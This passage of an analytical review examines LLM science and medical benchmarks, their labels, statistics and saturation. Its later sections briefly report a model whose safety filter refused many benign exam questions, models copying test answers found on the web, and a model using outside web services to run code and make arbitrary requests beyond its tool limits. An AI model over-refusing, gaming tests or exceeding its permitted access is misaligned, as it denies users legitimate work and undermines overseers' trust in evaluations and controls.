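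Larger general models did worse at this job. GPT-4o agreed with the reference labels on 62% of the MedXpertQA questions and 56% of the questions from other benchmarks, where guessing would give 50%. This matters because other teams use such models to sort questions. *MediQAl* (2025), a French medical benchmark, used GPT-4o to label questions as reasoning or understanding, and a manual review found 72 clear errors in 858 labels. As with SciBench's error labels, the reviewers saw each label before judging it, which may have made them lenient.

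### Are models worse at the reasoning questions?

Thapa and colleagues report that models consistently scored lower on reasoning-heavy questions than on knowledge-heavy ones. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, scored 68.9% on the reasoning-heavy questions and 77.0% on the knowledge-heavy ones. But MedXpertQA, a very hard benchmark, supplies 40% of the reasoning-heavy questions and only 9% of the knowledge-heavy ones. The last two columns below therefore leave it out and combine the scores on the other ten benchmarks, weighted by the number of questions.

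| Model, accuracy in % | Knowledge-heavy | Reasoning-heavy | Knowledge-heavy, without MedXpertQA | Reasoning-heavy, without MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 77.0 | 68.9 | 81 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.3 | 64.3 | 79 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 58.5 | 77 | 81 |

Without MedXpertQA, all three models scored higher on the reasoning-heavy questions than on the others. Even within MedXpertQA, o4-mini did better on the reasoning questions (45.0%) than on the others (41.7%). The overall gap therefore comes from one difficult benchmark, not from a general weakness in reasoning.

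The team also started each reply with a wrong answer and an expression of doubt, to see whether the model would recover. The scores of o4-mini hardly changed. MedReason-8B, a small medical model, fell from 54.9% to 28.1% on knowledge-heavy questions and from 41.2% to 16.8% on reasoning-heavy ones. The paper concludes that reasoning suffers more, which is true as a proportion of the starting score (a 59% loss on reasoning against 49% on knowledge), but in percentage points MedReason-8B lost slightly more on the knowledge questions.

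A training experiment gives better evidence about whether the labels pick out two separate abilities. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the same study, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on three sets of 7,627 hard questions using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Before training, the model scored 60.5% on knowledge-heavy test questions and 47.1% on reasoning-heavy ones.

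| Hard questions used for training | Knowledge-heavy test, % | Reasoning-heavy test, % |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-heavy | 63.6 | 49.0 |
| Knowledge-heavy | 62.7 | 48.7 |
| Random mix | 62.6 | 48.9 |

Training on reasoning-heavy questions and training on knowledge-heavy ones produced gains in the reasoning score that differed by 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. If the abilities were separate, the reasoning-heavy questions should have raised that score much more.

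Better labels wouldn't fully solve the problem of classifying questions, because whether an answer comes from recall depends on the model as well as the question. A model that has read hundreds of cases like the mechanic's may recognise the pattern at once, as an experienced doctor would. Another model may have to work out a fact that most students memorise.

### Selecting the questions that reward effort

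Running a reasoning model on the same questions at low and high effort can help separate recall from reasoning. The model has learned the same facts at both settings, so a question it solves only at high effort presumably needs more reasoning.

*Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* combines parts of ten benchmarks, including SciBench and SciEval, in a suite called SciReas. The team considered 111 subtasks and kept the 75 that seemed to need both outside knowledge and several steps of reasoning. They then sampled the larger subtasks, which left 15,567 questions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini answered these at low and high reasoning effort. The 1,260 questions that at least one model got wrong at low effort and right at high effort form a subset called SciReas-Pro.

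GPT-5 scored 3.01 points higher at high reasoning effort than at low effort on the whole suite, and 12.22 points higher on SciReas-Pro. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap was 0.35 points on the whole suite and 2.30 points on SciReas-Pro.

The filter can also select questions by chance. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so one that has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly at either effort setting will fail at low effort and succeed at high effort a quarter of the time. Suppose o3-mini and o4-mini each had a 50% chance on 2,000 of the SciReas questions, regardless of effort. The filter would keep about 875 of them, more than two thirds of the size of SciReas-Pro, even though effort made no difference.

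For this reason, the gap for o3-mini or o4-mini on SciReas-Pro would mean very little. GPT-5's gap is better evidence because GPT-5 wasn't used in the selection, and a lucky run by o3-mini doesn't make GPT-5 more likely to get lucky at high effort. Its gap of 12.22 points is about 154 questions, far too many to be chance. Gemini's gap of 2.30 points is only 29 questions and could be chance.

The team also repeated the selection with Qwen3-32B, an open model that can run with or without reasoning. This produced 3,208 questions. Claude Sonnet 4's gap rose from 1.8 points on the full suite to 7.2 on the new set, so the method doesn't depend on OpenAI's models.

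But the gap between low and high effort could also widen because the filter removes questions on which effort makes no difference. If effort didn't change GPT-5's results on three quarters of the questions, a 12-point gain on the remaining quarter would be only 3 points overall. Any filter that keeps borderline questions will widen the gap to some extent. The team could test for this with the questions that o3-mini or o4-mini got right at low effort and wrong at high effort. These are also borderline, but there is no reason to think they need more reasoning. If GPT-5's gap were just as wide on them, SciReas-Pro would be selecting for difficulty.

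The paper offers three other checks, and none is very strong:

- *Agreement between models.* On SciEval, o3-mini and o4-mini agreed 94.3% of the time on whether a question needed high effort. If each had picked 3% of the questions at random, they would still have agreed on about 94%.
- *Comparing questions.* GPT-4.1 saw a SciReas-Pro question next to another SciReas question and chose the first as needing more reasoning 71% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%.
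- *Explaining failures.* GPT-4.1 blamed 91% of the low-effort failures on reasoning, and the team blamed 90% in a sample of 80. But GPT-4.1's prompt called the model that had failed a "low-reasoning model", which suggests the answer.

SciReas-Pro is also mostly about calculation. By the team's count, 93% of its questions contain numbers that suggest a need for mathematics, compared with 64% in SciReas. Extra reasoning effort raised o3-mini's score by 20.3 points on SciBench, where nearly every problem is a calculation, but gave no gain on the SciEval questions. A model that does well on SciReas-Pro is probably careful with long calculations, but it isn't necessarily good at judging evidence or choosing between explanations.

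The assumption behind the method is questionable too. A model has the same facts stored at low and high effort, but working longer may help it recall them. Some SciReas-Pro questions could therefore test recall rather than reasoning.

### Giving the model the facts

The same team tested recall more directly with a procedure called KRUX:

1. DeepSeek-R1 answers a question and writes out its working.
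2. A second prompt asks DeepSeek-R1 to list the general facts in that working, without details of the question.
3. A weaker model receives those facts followed by the question.

If the facts help, the weaker model either didn't know them or didn't think of them.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, answered 35.27% of the 448 questions in GPQA correctly without help. When given facts from DeepSeek-R1's working, it averaged 47.19% over five runs with the facts in different orders, a gain of about 53 questions. The researchers had also trained three versions of Qwen on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions in mathematics, science or both. The table compares all four models when given facts from their own working and from DeepSeek-R1's.

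| Model, accuracy in % | GPQA, own facts | GPQA, R1's facts | MMLU-Pro, own facts | MMLU-Pro, R1's facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2 | 47.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 |
| Trained on mathematics | 39.5 | 53.5 | 66.9 | 74.0 |
| Trained on science | 41.6 | 52.5 | 64.7 | 69.7 |
| Trained on both | 40.8 | 54.5 | 65.7 | 71.6 |

Given facts from DeepSeek-R1, the original Qwen model beat the best reasoning-trained version without them by more than 5 points on GPQA, but by only 2 points on MMLU-Pro. The reasoning-trained versions also improved when given the facts, and they scored higher than the original model with the same facts.

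Some of the gain might come from leaked answers. To check, the team read the facts extracted from 300 worked solutions and found none that referred to an answer option or gave the answer away. They also gave Qwen the facts from its own working, which left its GPQA score almost unchanged. This suggests that the extraction step doesn't itself add useful information.

However, in the paper's printed example, the extracted facts fairly clearly leak the answer. The question asks which of four structures is not involved in a muscle-disease treatment, in which a drug makes cells skip a faulty section of a gene. Option C is "R-loops". One of the facts from Qwen's working is that the process "does not involve R-loops". DeepSeek-R1's list has a milder version, that R-loops are not directly involved in the relevant kind of splicing. Both statements are general enough to follow the extraction rules,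 but they come close to answering the question.

Giving Qwen its own facts doesn't rule this out either. If Qwen's working leads to a wrong answer, the facts will tend to support that answer, and the score won't change. DeepSeek-R1's working leads to the right answer more often.

Even a list of key facts with no leaks can act as a hint, because choosing the relevant facts is part of solving the problem. In SciBench's question about the growing pile of ore, a student who reads "the volume of a cone is one third of its base area times its height" learns both the formula and that it is the one to use. The team acknowledges that the key facts may make a problem easier even for a model that already knew them.

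One experiment on MMLU-Pro mixed the relevant facts for each question with facts from five other questions in the same subject and shuffled the list. The models still improved, but because the relevant facts were in the list, this mainly shows that they can ignore distractions. A stricter test would draw the facts from a textbook chapter on the topic, chosen by someone who hadn't seen the solution.

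### Does reasoning training help a model remember?

The version of Qwen trained only on mathematics did better on GPQA's science questions than the original. The training might have taught it new facts or made it better at using facts it had already learned.

To test whether mathematics training had added knowledge, the team took the facts from the trained model's working on GPQA and turned them into quiz questions. The original Qwen answered 72.3% of these correctly and the trained version 73.0%. On facts from MMLU-Pro, the original scored 82.5% and the trained version 81.5%. The training had therefore added little or no relevant knowledge.

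The team then gave the original Qwen the facts that the trained version had used on MMLU-Pro. Its score rose to 63.7%, from 59.0% when it was given facts from its own working. So the original could recall most of these facts when quizzed on them directly, but it was worse than the trained version at recalling them when answering questions that required them.

I find this the most convincing result in the paper, although the hint problem applies here too. The trained version's list may have been more useful partly because it pointed towards a better solution.

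The exact size of these effects is less certain. Compared with using its own facts, the original Qwen gained 13.0 points on GPQA when DeepSeek-R1 extracted the facts, but only 8.5 when Qwen3-30B extracted them. KRUX tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger models know more, so missing facts probably explain fewer of their errors.

### Matching the steps and changing the facts

*ISOSCI* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) compares pairs of problems that are meant to need the same steps but different facts. One problem asks for the pressure of 2.0 moles of gas at 300 kelvin in 49.2 litres. The solver recalls the ideal gas law, puts in the numbers and gets about 1.0 atmosphere. Its partner asks for the pH of a weak acid, and the solver again recalls a formula, puts in the numbers and gets 2.87.

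In each of the 144 pairs, the first problem usually comes from an existing benchmark, such as SciBench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the second, and three language models checked that the two matched.

The team compared models with and without reasoning. They counted a gain as dependent on knowledge if reasoning fixed a wrong answer on only one problem in a pair, and as a gain in reasoning if it fixed both. By this measure, 63 of 69 gains, or 91.3%, depended on knowledge.

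This sounds like strong evidence that reasoning modes mostly help with recall. But random changes would give nearly the same result. If 20 answers scattered among 288 problems happen to change from wrong to right, two of them will rarely land in the same pair. The number of shared gains to expect by chance is

(gains on first problems × gains on second problems) / 144.

For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model compared with the standard model Qwen2.5-72B, this gives 15 × 7 / 144, or about 0.7.

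| Comparison | Gain on one problem only | Gain on both | Gains on both expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 16 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on and off | 17 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning on and off | 8 | 0 | Under 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B | 14 | 4 | 0.7 |
| **Total** | **63** | **6** | **1.9** |

If all the gains were random, about 97% would fall on only one problem in a pair, but the observed share was 91.3%. Six gains were shared by both problems, where chance predicts about two, and QwQ-32B accounts for four of the six. If anything, this is weak evidence that reasoning sometimes carries over from one subject to another. The numbers are small, though, and the two problems in a pair also share a format and a similar level of difficulty, which could make gains cluster.

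In two of the comparisons, turning on reasoning barely changed the score. It corrected 21 of Qwen3-32B's answers and made 20 others wrong. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, it corrected 8 and made 9 others wrong. It makes little sense to say that 100% of Gemini's gains depended on knowledge, because its overall score fell.

The measure would be biased even without random changes. Suppose a model already solves the gas problem without reasoning but makes an arithmetic mistake in the pH problem. Reasoning can then fix only the pH answer, and the measure counts that arithmetic correction as a gain in knowledge. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their figure an upper bound.

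Some of the pairs are also flawed. In one printed example, both problems ask for the probability that a sample average falls within a given range. One is about oxygen intake and the other about salt solutions, but both need the same statistics, so the required facts don't differ. The answer key gives 0.6247 for both, which is right for the first problem, but the answer to the second is about 0.878.

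### Missing replies and the o3-mini result

Abdaljalil and colleagues also report that o3-mini scored 36.8% on their benchmark, compared with 61.5% for GPT-4o-mini, although o3-mini beat GPT-4o-mini by 19.2 points on GPQA Diamond. They conclude that the choice of benchmark determines whether reasoning models look useful.

About 23% of all calls to the models in the study returned no valid reply, mostly because the reply hit the length limit. The published scores on the paired problems must count these replies as wrong, although an appendix describes them as excluded from the analysis. The scores cover all 288 problems, and Qwen3-32B's score rises from 37% to 54% once the invalid replies are removed.

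Invalid replies don't explain the o3-mini result, because it gave only 12 on the paired problems. If all 12 had been correct, it would still have scored only about 41%.

A fault elsewhere in the evaluation seems more likely than a real weakness in o3-mini. The same study reports a score of 60.0% for o3-mini on science questions from MMLU, but in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* the model scored 82% to 85% on a sample from the harder MMLU-Pro. There is a similar discrepancy for Qwen3-32B, which scored 28.2% on SciBench with reasoning on, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 68.2% in the SciReas evaluation. Until these differences are explained, the o3-mini comparison isn't good evidence about reasoning.

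Matched pairs are still a good idea. A stronger version would run each model many times on every problem to separate real improvements from random changes. It would also focus on pairs where the model fails both problems without reasoning, so that reasoning could improve both results.

### What the methods agree on

The most consistent finding is that recall and reasoning improve together. In the medical experiment, training on knowledge-heavy questions raised scores on reasoning-heavy ones about as much as training on reasoning-heavy questions did. In KRUX, training on mathematics made Qwen better at recalling scientific facts from its earlier training. The two studies used different models, subjects and training methods, which makes their agreement more persuasive.

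It is hard to divide a score into percentages for recall and reasoning. If a model does better on SciBench after working for longer, it may have calculated more carefully, recalled a formula it would otherwise have missed, or both. For a particular wrong answer, the most practical check is to supply the missing formula and ask again. If the model still fails, the missing formula probably wasn't the only problem. If it succeeds, a quiz question about the formula can help show whether the model can't recall it or just failed to recall it for this problem.

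## Can these tests still tell strong models apart, and what do newer ones ask?

SciBench and SciEval can no longer rank strong models reliably. GPT-4's best SciBench score was 43.2%, but by 2025 several models had scored above 70%, too close together for their order to mean much. AGIEval may leave more room for scores to improve, but its public leaderboard lists only older models.

### Seven models on SciBench and SciEval

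*Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* reports scores for the same models on both benchmarks as part of its SciReas suite. The table shows these scores in per cent at high reasoning effort, with three newer tests for comparison. An asterisk marks a score based on only selected parts of a benchmark, which isn't comparable with a score on the full test.

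| Model | SciBench | SciEval* | SciKnowEval* | GPQA | SuperGPQA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.0 | 86.1 | 46.7 | 82.4 | 62.4 |
| o3 | 72.1 | 82.7 | 51.9 | 79.9 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.2 | 85.1 | 47.6 | 79.5 | 60.4 |
| o4-mini | 69.7 | 87.5 | 51.1 | 74.6 | 57.1 |
| o3-mini | 66.3 | 83.4 | 51.9 | 73.9 | 54.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.1 | 85.8 | 43.3 | 69.0 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 68.2 | 84.0 | 41.8 | 55.8 | 38.3 |

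The SciBench scores are consistent with a test of 692 problems, the number of text-only problems in the benchmark's final version. If the models took that version, o3 solved one more problem than GPT-5 and 13 more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 95% confidence interval around a score of 72% extends about 23 problems in each direction, so the order of the top four models could easily be due to chance.

The most surprising result is that Qwen3-8B, a small model, was less than 4 points behind GPT-5 on SciBench and beat both o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 there, despite being almost 27 points behind GPT-5 on GPQA.

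On the SciEval questions, o4-mini came first and o3 last, although o3 is the stronger model on most of the other tests. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 each scored 1 to 2 points lower at high reasoning effort than at low. These drops may be noise, but there is no sign that more reasoning helps.

The team's averaging method adds to the noise in the SciEval scores. It weights six categories equally, although one of them, physics application, has at most 36 questions. Each of those questions is worth at least 0.46 points of the overall score, compared with 0.08 points for a question in a category of 200. Adding back the basic knowledge questions, which were already easy for GPT-4, would probably bring the scores even closer to the maximum.

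### Why do the best models stop near 72%?

Either the models get the remaining 28% of SciBench problems wrong, or SciBench marks some correct answers as wrong. If a quarter of the problems had a bad answer key or a missing condition, a score of 72% would mean the model solved 96% of the other problems.

Several results suggest that faulty marking is limiting the top scores on SciBench. A small model nearly matched the best ones, as would happen if the marking capped their scores. More effort added only 1.6 points for GPT-5 and 2.4 for o3, compared with 4.8 and 4.5 on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested here in a preview version, later reached the gold medal standard on new physics and chemistry olympiads. It would be odd for such a model to fail 30% of undergraduate textbook problems, many of which need a familiar formula and careful arithmetic.

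SciBench also has known faults that could cause this, such as answers rounded to three decimal places and powers of ten written in the unit instead of the number.

The olympiad comparison is imperfect because olympiad markers give credit for correct steps and SciBench doesn't. Some of SciBench's textbooks also cover statistical thermodynamics and quantum chemistry, which may be harder for models than their olympiad results suggest.

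Researchers could largely settle how much of the missing 28 points comes from marking errors by reading the problems that GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all missed. If all three models gave the same number and it differs from the answer key, the key or the question is probably wrong, because separate mistakes rarely lead to the same number. An answer that differs from the key by an exact power of ten would suggest a unit mismatch. Three different wrong answers would suggest a hard problem. Marking errors seem to account for a large part of the missing points, but the size of that part will remain unknown until someone does this check.

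### AGIEval's leaderboard stops before reasoning models

In July 2024, GPT-4o had the top score, 71.4%, in the first table of the AGIEval leaderboard that Zhong and colleagues maintain. Meta's largest Llama 3 model scored 69.9%, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 63%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 52.7%. The leaderboard has no reasoning models.

The Llama 3 scores are for base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't had the later training that turns them into assistants. Developers often use AGIEval at this stage because a base model can answer multiple-choice questions after seeing a few examples. GPT-4o had already been through that later training, so its 1.5-point lead is weak evidence of which developer had the better base model.

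A model's reported score also varies from table to table. GPT-4o's average ranges from 62.3% to 71.9% across six tables, and its lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo ranges from 11 to 22 points. Comparisons with the original paper are also unreliable. In 2023, GPT-4 averaged 73.1% on seven English multiple-choice exams when it wrote a chain of thought, which is higher than the newer GPT-4o's average in any of the tables. The difference probably reflects different prompts or tasks, not a decline in ability.

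Parts of AGIEval were close to saturation from the start. GPT-4 scored above 90% on SAT Math and gaokao English. The model's weakest English multiple-choice task was the LSAT's analytical puzzles, which require the careful deduction that reasoning models are trained to do. The overall average, near 70%, could therefore rise quickly with a newer model.

### Tests that disagree about which model is better

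Two benchmarks can have very different average scores and still put models in the same order. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²),

where x and y are a model's scores on the two tests and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all models. A value of 1 means that the scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship.

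The team behind SciReas found a close correlation between GPQA and SuperGPQA, but much weaker ones between GPQA and either SciEval or SciRIFF, a set of questions about scientific papers. The published high-effort scores of the six larger models in the table show the same pattern:

| Test compared with GPQA | Correlation, six models |
|---|---|
| SuperGPQA* | 0.98 |
| SciBench | 0.86 |
| SciKnowEval* | 0.27 |
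| SciRIFF* | 0.03 |
| SciEval* | −0.17 |

*Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* attributes the weak correlations to format, because SciRIFF and SciEval include free-form and fill-in questions while GPQA is multiple-choice. Format may play a part, but it doesn't explain all the results. SciBench has only free-response problems, yet its scores correlate fairly closely with GPQA's, and the SciEval questions that the team kept are mostly multiple-choice.

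A simpler explanation for SciEval is that all the models have nearly the same score, so much of their order is due to chance. If only a share R of the variation in scores reflects real differences, the correlation shrinks by a factor of about √R. With R at 40%, even two tests of the same ability would correlate at only 0.63. The figures in the table are also rough because they cover only six models.

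Some disagreements are too large for this explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat o3 by 11.6 points on OlympiadBench, but o3 led by 9.8 points on the selected LabBench questions, which cover laboratory protocols, DNA sequences and cloning. A biologist and a mathematician could therefore reasonably choose different models.

Individual models can also do unusually well on a single test. Qwen3-32B was well above the trend on SciBench, and DeepSeek-V3 and the first version of DeepSeek-R1 did better on MMLU-Pro than their overall results would suggest. The SciReas paper suggests that developers may tune models for particular tasks or skills. Qwen's result has at least two other possible explanations: SciBench may have a ceiling that lets weaker models catch up, or Qwen3-32B may have seen its problems in training. Earlier research found strong signs that Qwen models had seen other benchmarks in training.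 New textbook-style problems with checked answers would help separate these explanations.

### SciKnowEval's top level

SciKnowEval, like SciEval, sorts its questions by the ability they are meant to test. Its five levels are memory, comprehension, reasoning, discernment (which includes safety questions) and application. The first version had about 50,000 questions in biology and chemistry, and a later one had about 70,000 after Feng and colleagues added physics and materials science. A SciKnowEval score is hard to interpret without knowing which version and levels were used.

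SciReas says in one part of its appendix that it kept level 3 and above, and in another that it kept only level 5. The list of eight tasks fits the second description.

A low score alone is weak evidence that a test is still useful. At level 5, o3-mini and o3 tied for the best score, only 51.9%. GPT-5 scored 5 points lower, although it beat o3-mini on eight of the ten benchmarks in the suite. More reasoning effort changed scores by 3 points at most. If stronger models and longer reasoning don't raise a score, the missing points may depend on something other than scientific ability, such as how closely an answer matches the expected wording.

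### Three tests of expert knowledge

GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam all use questions at or above graduate level, but their makers tried to keep the questions hard in different ways.

| | GPQA | SuperGPQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 448, with a harder "Diamond" set of 198 | 26,529 | 2,500 |
| Main idea | Skilled outsiders fail even with web access | 285 graduate disciplines, up to ten options | Leading models of the time fail |
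| Best score at release | 39% (GPT-4, 2023) | 61.8% (DeepSeek-R1, 2025) | Under 10% (2025) |
| Later score | 94.5% on Diamond (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) | 62.4% on science and engineering (GPT-5, 2025) | 59.0% (Claude Mythos 5, June 2026) |

### GPQA is nearly saturated

For GPQA, specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote multiple-choice questions and other specialists in the same field checked them. Rein, Hou and colleagues then gave the questions to skilled people from other fields, who could search the web for as long as they liked. These non-specialists spent more than half an hour per question on average and got 34% right, compared with 65% for specialists and 25% expected from guessing.

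This was a clever way to show that a question needs expertise and can't be answered with a quick search. But a model may have learned the necessary facts in training, and it can know all three fields, while each human tester was an outsider in two of them.

The April 2026 scores come from Anthropic's system card, a report that a developer publishes with a new model. be7a, in *System Card*, a Hacker News post, copied its results table:

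| Model | GPQA Diamond, % | Humanity's Last Exam without tools, % |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 94.5 | 56.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8 | 39.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3 | 40.0 |

The notes in *Claude Mythos Preview* give the same scores for the Mythos model, to two decimal places on GPQA. The four models' scores on GPQA Diamond span 3.2 points, or about six questions. The 95% interval around a score of 94% extends just as far on either side, so the test can't reliably rank them. On Humanity's Last Exam, Mythos Preview leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 12.4 points, or about 310 questions.

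Mythos 5, a newer model, didn't improve on this. It scored 94.1% on GPQA Diamond, according to figures posted in the Hacker News thread *System Card* in June, while its score on Humanity's Last Exam rose to 59.0%. The 11 or 12 GPQA questions it missed may be very hard, ambiguous or wrongly keyed, and in any case there are too few of them to measure further progress.

### When a safety filter lowers the score

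When models score near the maximum, refusals can affect a model's score more than its knowledge of science does. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has extra safeguards against dangerous requests in areas such as biology and chemistry. These safeguards also blocked many exam questions.

Vals AI, a company that tests models, reports in *Claude Fable 5* that it sent each question Fable 5 refused to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond this way, but 55.56% if refusals counted as wrong, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. The difference is about 75 questions, so Opus 4.8 supplied roughly 40% of the correct answers credited to Fable 5.

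Fable 5's lower score is what a user would get without the second model, and its higher score comes from two models working together, so neither measures what Fable 5 knows. Mythos 5's 94.1% is a better guide to the underlying model's ability.

The effect was smaller across a broader set of tests. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026), another company that tests models, recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. A benchmark score should now come with the number of refusals and an explanation of how the tester handled them. Otherwise, readers may mistake a stricter filter for weaker ability in science.

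### SuperGPQA adds breadth and precision

SuperGPQA extends this kind of test to 285 disciplines, including many that other benchmarks leave out, such as branches of agriculture and light industry. It has 26,529 questions, enough to measure small differences between models. At an accuracy of 62%, its standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for a test of 198 questions.

The SciReas scores suggest that models still have room to improve on SuperGPQA. The six larger models scored between 49.8% and 62.4% on its science and engineering questions, and Qwen3-8B scored 38.3%. These results are from 2025, and current models would probably score higher.

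SuperGPQA's correlation of 0.98 with GPQA also suggests that it measures much the same ability with less noise, at least in science and engineering. That is useful when GPQA is nearly saturated, but adding SuperGPQA won't reveal much about a different ability. Having more questions also doesn't correct faults that the questions share. Earlier experiments found that the wrong options give away the answer to some SuperGPQA questions. A score based on 26,000 questions is very precise, but it still includes any benefit models get from such clues.

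### How Humanity's Last Exam became so hard

Phan and colleagues (2025) invited specialists around the world to submit questions for Humanity's Last Exam. Leading models tried each question first, and only the questions they failed went on to human reviewers. The low scores at release were therefore partly a result of this selection, and they do not measure how far the models were from expert ability in general.

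The filter also concentrates errors. Suppose 5% of 10,000 submitted questions have a wrong answer key, and models answer 80% of the sound questions correctly. The filter removes those and keeps 1,900 sound questions. It also keeps nearly all of the 500 questions with wrong keys, because a correct answer to them counts as a failure. Wrong keys now make up 21% of the set. In general, if e is the share of wrong keys at the start and f is the share of sound questions that models fail, the share after filtering is

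e / (e + (1 − e)f).

As models improve, f gets smaller and the problem gets worse. Human reviewers can remove many of these errors, but they have to find them in questions that few people can answer. That difficulty helps explain the high error rates that later audits of the exam reported.

Scores have still risen fast, from under 10% in January 2025 to 59.0% in June 2026. The exam separates current models much better than GPQA does, and its published scores aren't near saturation. But models may be closer to the highest achievable score than 59% suggests, because they can't be expected to match wrong answers in the key. That highest score is unknown.

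### With and without the web

Developers report two scores on Humanity's Last Exam, one with tools such as web search and code, and one without. Tools raised Mythos Preview's score from 56.8% to 64.7% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 40.0% to 53.1%. The weaker model gained more, perhaps because it could look up facts that the stronger one could recall, or because running code helped it more.

Models that can search the web can also find the exam's questions and answers online. For tests of Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and had another model read every transcript for signs of copied answers. It marked confirmed cases as wrong. The company also restricted the tool for opening web pages after finding that a model could use outside web services to run its own code and make arbitrary web requests.

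These precautions seem sensible, but they make scores from different developers harder to compare, because a developer that blocks fewer websites could get a higher score from the same model. Scores without tools are safer for comparing models, though they are further from how people use the models.

### What replaced them

Testing companies have begun to retire these benchmarks. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' October 2026 description of its methods, lists GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and the original Humanity's Last Exam under "Legacy Evaluations". The company's main index now uses HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that month that 60% of the index comes from tests with private questions or answers. HLE-Diamond isn't one of them, so it remains open to contamination.

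Separate scores for its two halves could be informative, but they depend on labels that people often dispute. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on HLE-Diamond and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

CritPt, another test in the index, consists of research-style problems in theoretical physics. Active physicists wrote them, and an answer can be a formula, a number or a short program, so guessing is almost useless. According to figures in the Hacker News thread, Mythos 5 scored 28.6% in June and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 27.1%. But hard questions are difficult to write well. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the 71 problem statements after reviewers flagged them as ambiguous, incomplete or mistyped.

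The newer tests also tend to be small. Artificial Analysis uses a private set of 40 CritPt problems and runs each one five times. At a score of 30%, the 95% interval for performance on similar problems would extend about 14 points either way. Repeated runs don't narrow this much, because they average out the randomness in a model's answers but add no new problems. A small lead on such a test may depend on which problems the physicists happened to write.

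### Asking for the right answer every time

A test can also separate strong models by scoring easy questions more strictly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 simple prompts in groups of four related questions. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but scored 80.5% to 92.4% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and related questions.

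Part of this wider gap comes from arithmetic alone. If a model has a 98% chance of getting each answer right, and its mistakes are independent, it will get four in a row right 92% of the time. A model with a 96% chance will do so 85% of the time. The gap grows from 2 points to 7, although the models differ no more than before. Stricter scoring increases the random error by about the same factor, so it doesn't automatically make a ranking more reliable.

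The strict measure can distinguish two models that make the same number of mistakes in different patterns. One may always fail the same few questions, while the other fails unpredictably across many. Their ordinary scores would be the same, but the first would score higher on the strict measure, and users could learn which questions not to give it. Researchers could also score SciEval this way by asking each question several times and reordering the options each time.

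## Does a high score predict useful scientific work?

SciBench's problem about the growing pile of ore has one right answer and gives every number the solver needs. An engineer at a real mine may first have to decide whether the pile is worth studying, then measure its slope because nobody recorded it. Exam-type questions don't test choosing a problem, noticing missing information, running and interpreting experiments, or working for weeks without knowing whether there is an answer. Even SciEval's twelve experiments require only written answers about standard university practicals.

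A test can still predict abilities it doesn't measure, as an entrance exam can help predict how students will do at university. To find out whether a benchmark does this, researchers have to give the same models both exam-type questions and tasks closer to research.

### Olympiad problems and research problems

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026; not the Wang of SciBench) is an OpenAI benchmark with two sets of questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The public version has 100 olympiad problems, written by former medallists and national team coaches, and 60 research problems, written by doctoral candidates, postdocs and professors. An olympiad answer is a number, a formula or a short phrase. A research problem should take a scientist at least three to five hours and needs a long answer, which GPT-5 marks against a 10-point list of criteria. An answer passes with at least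 7 points.

When OpenAI released the benchmark in December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad set and 25% on the research set. The pass mark may account for some of this gap, because a model that earned 6 points on every research problem would score 0%. The 25% score means GPT-5.2 passed about 15 of the 60 problems, not that it earned a quarter of the points.

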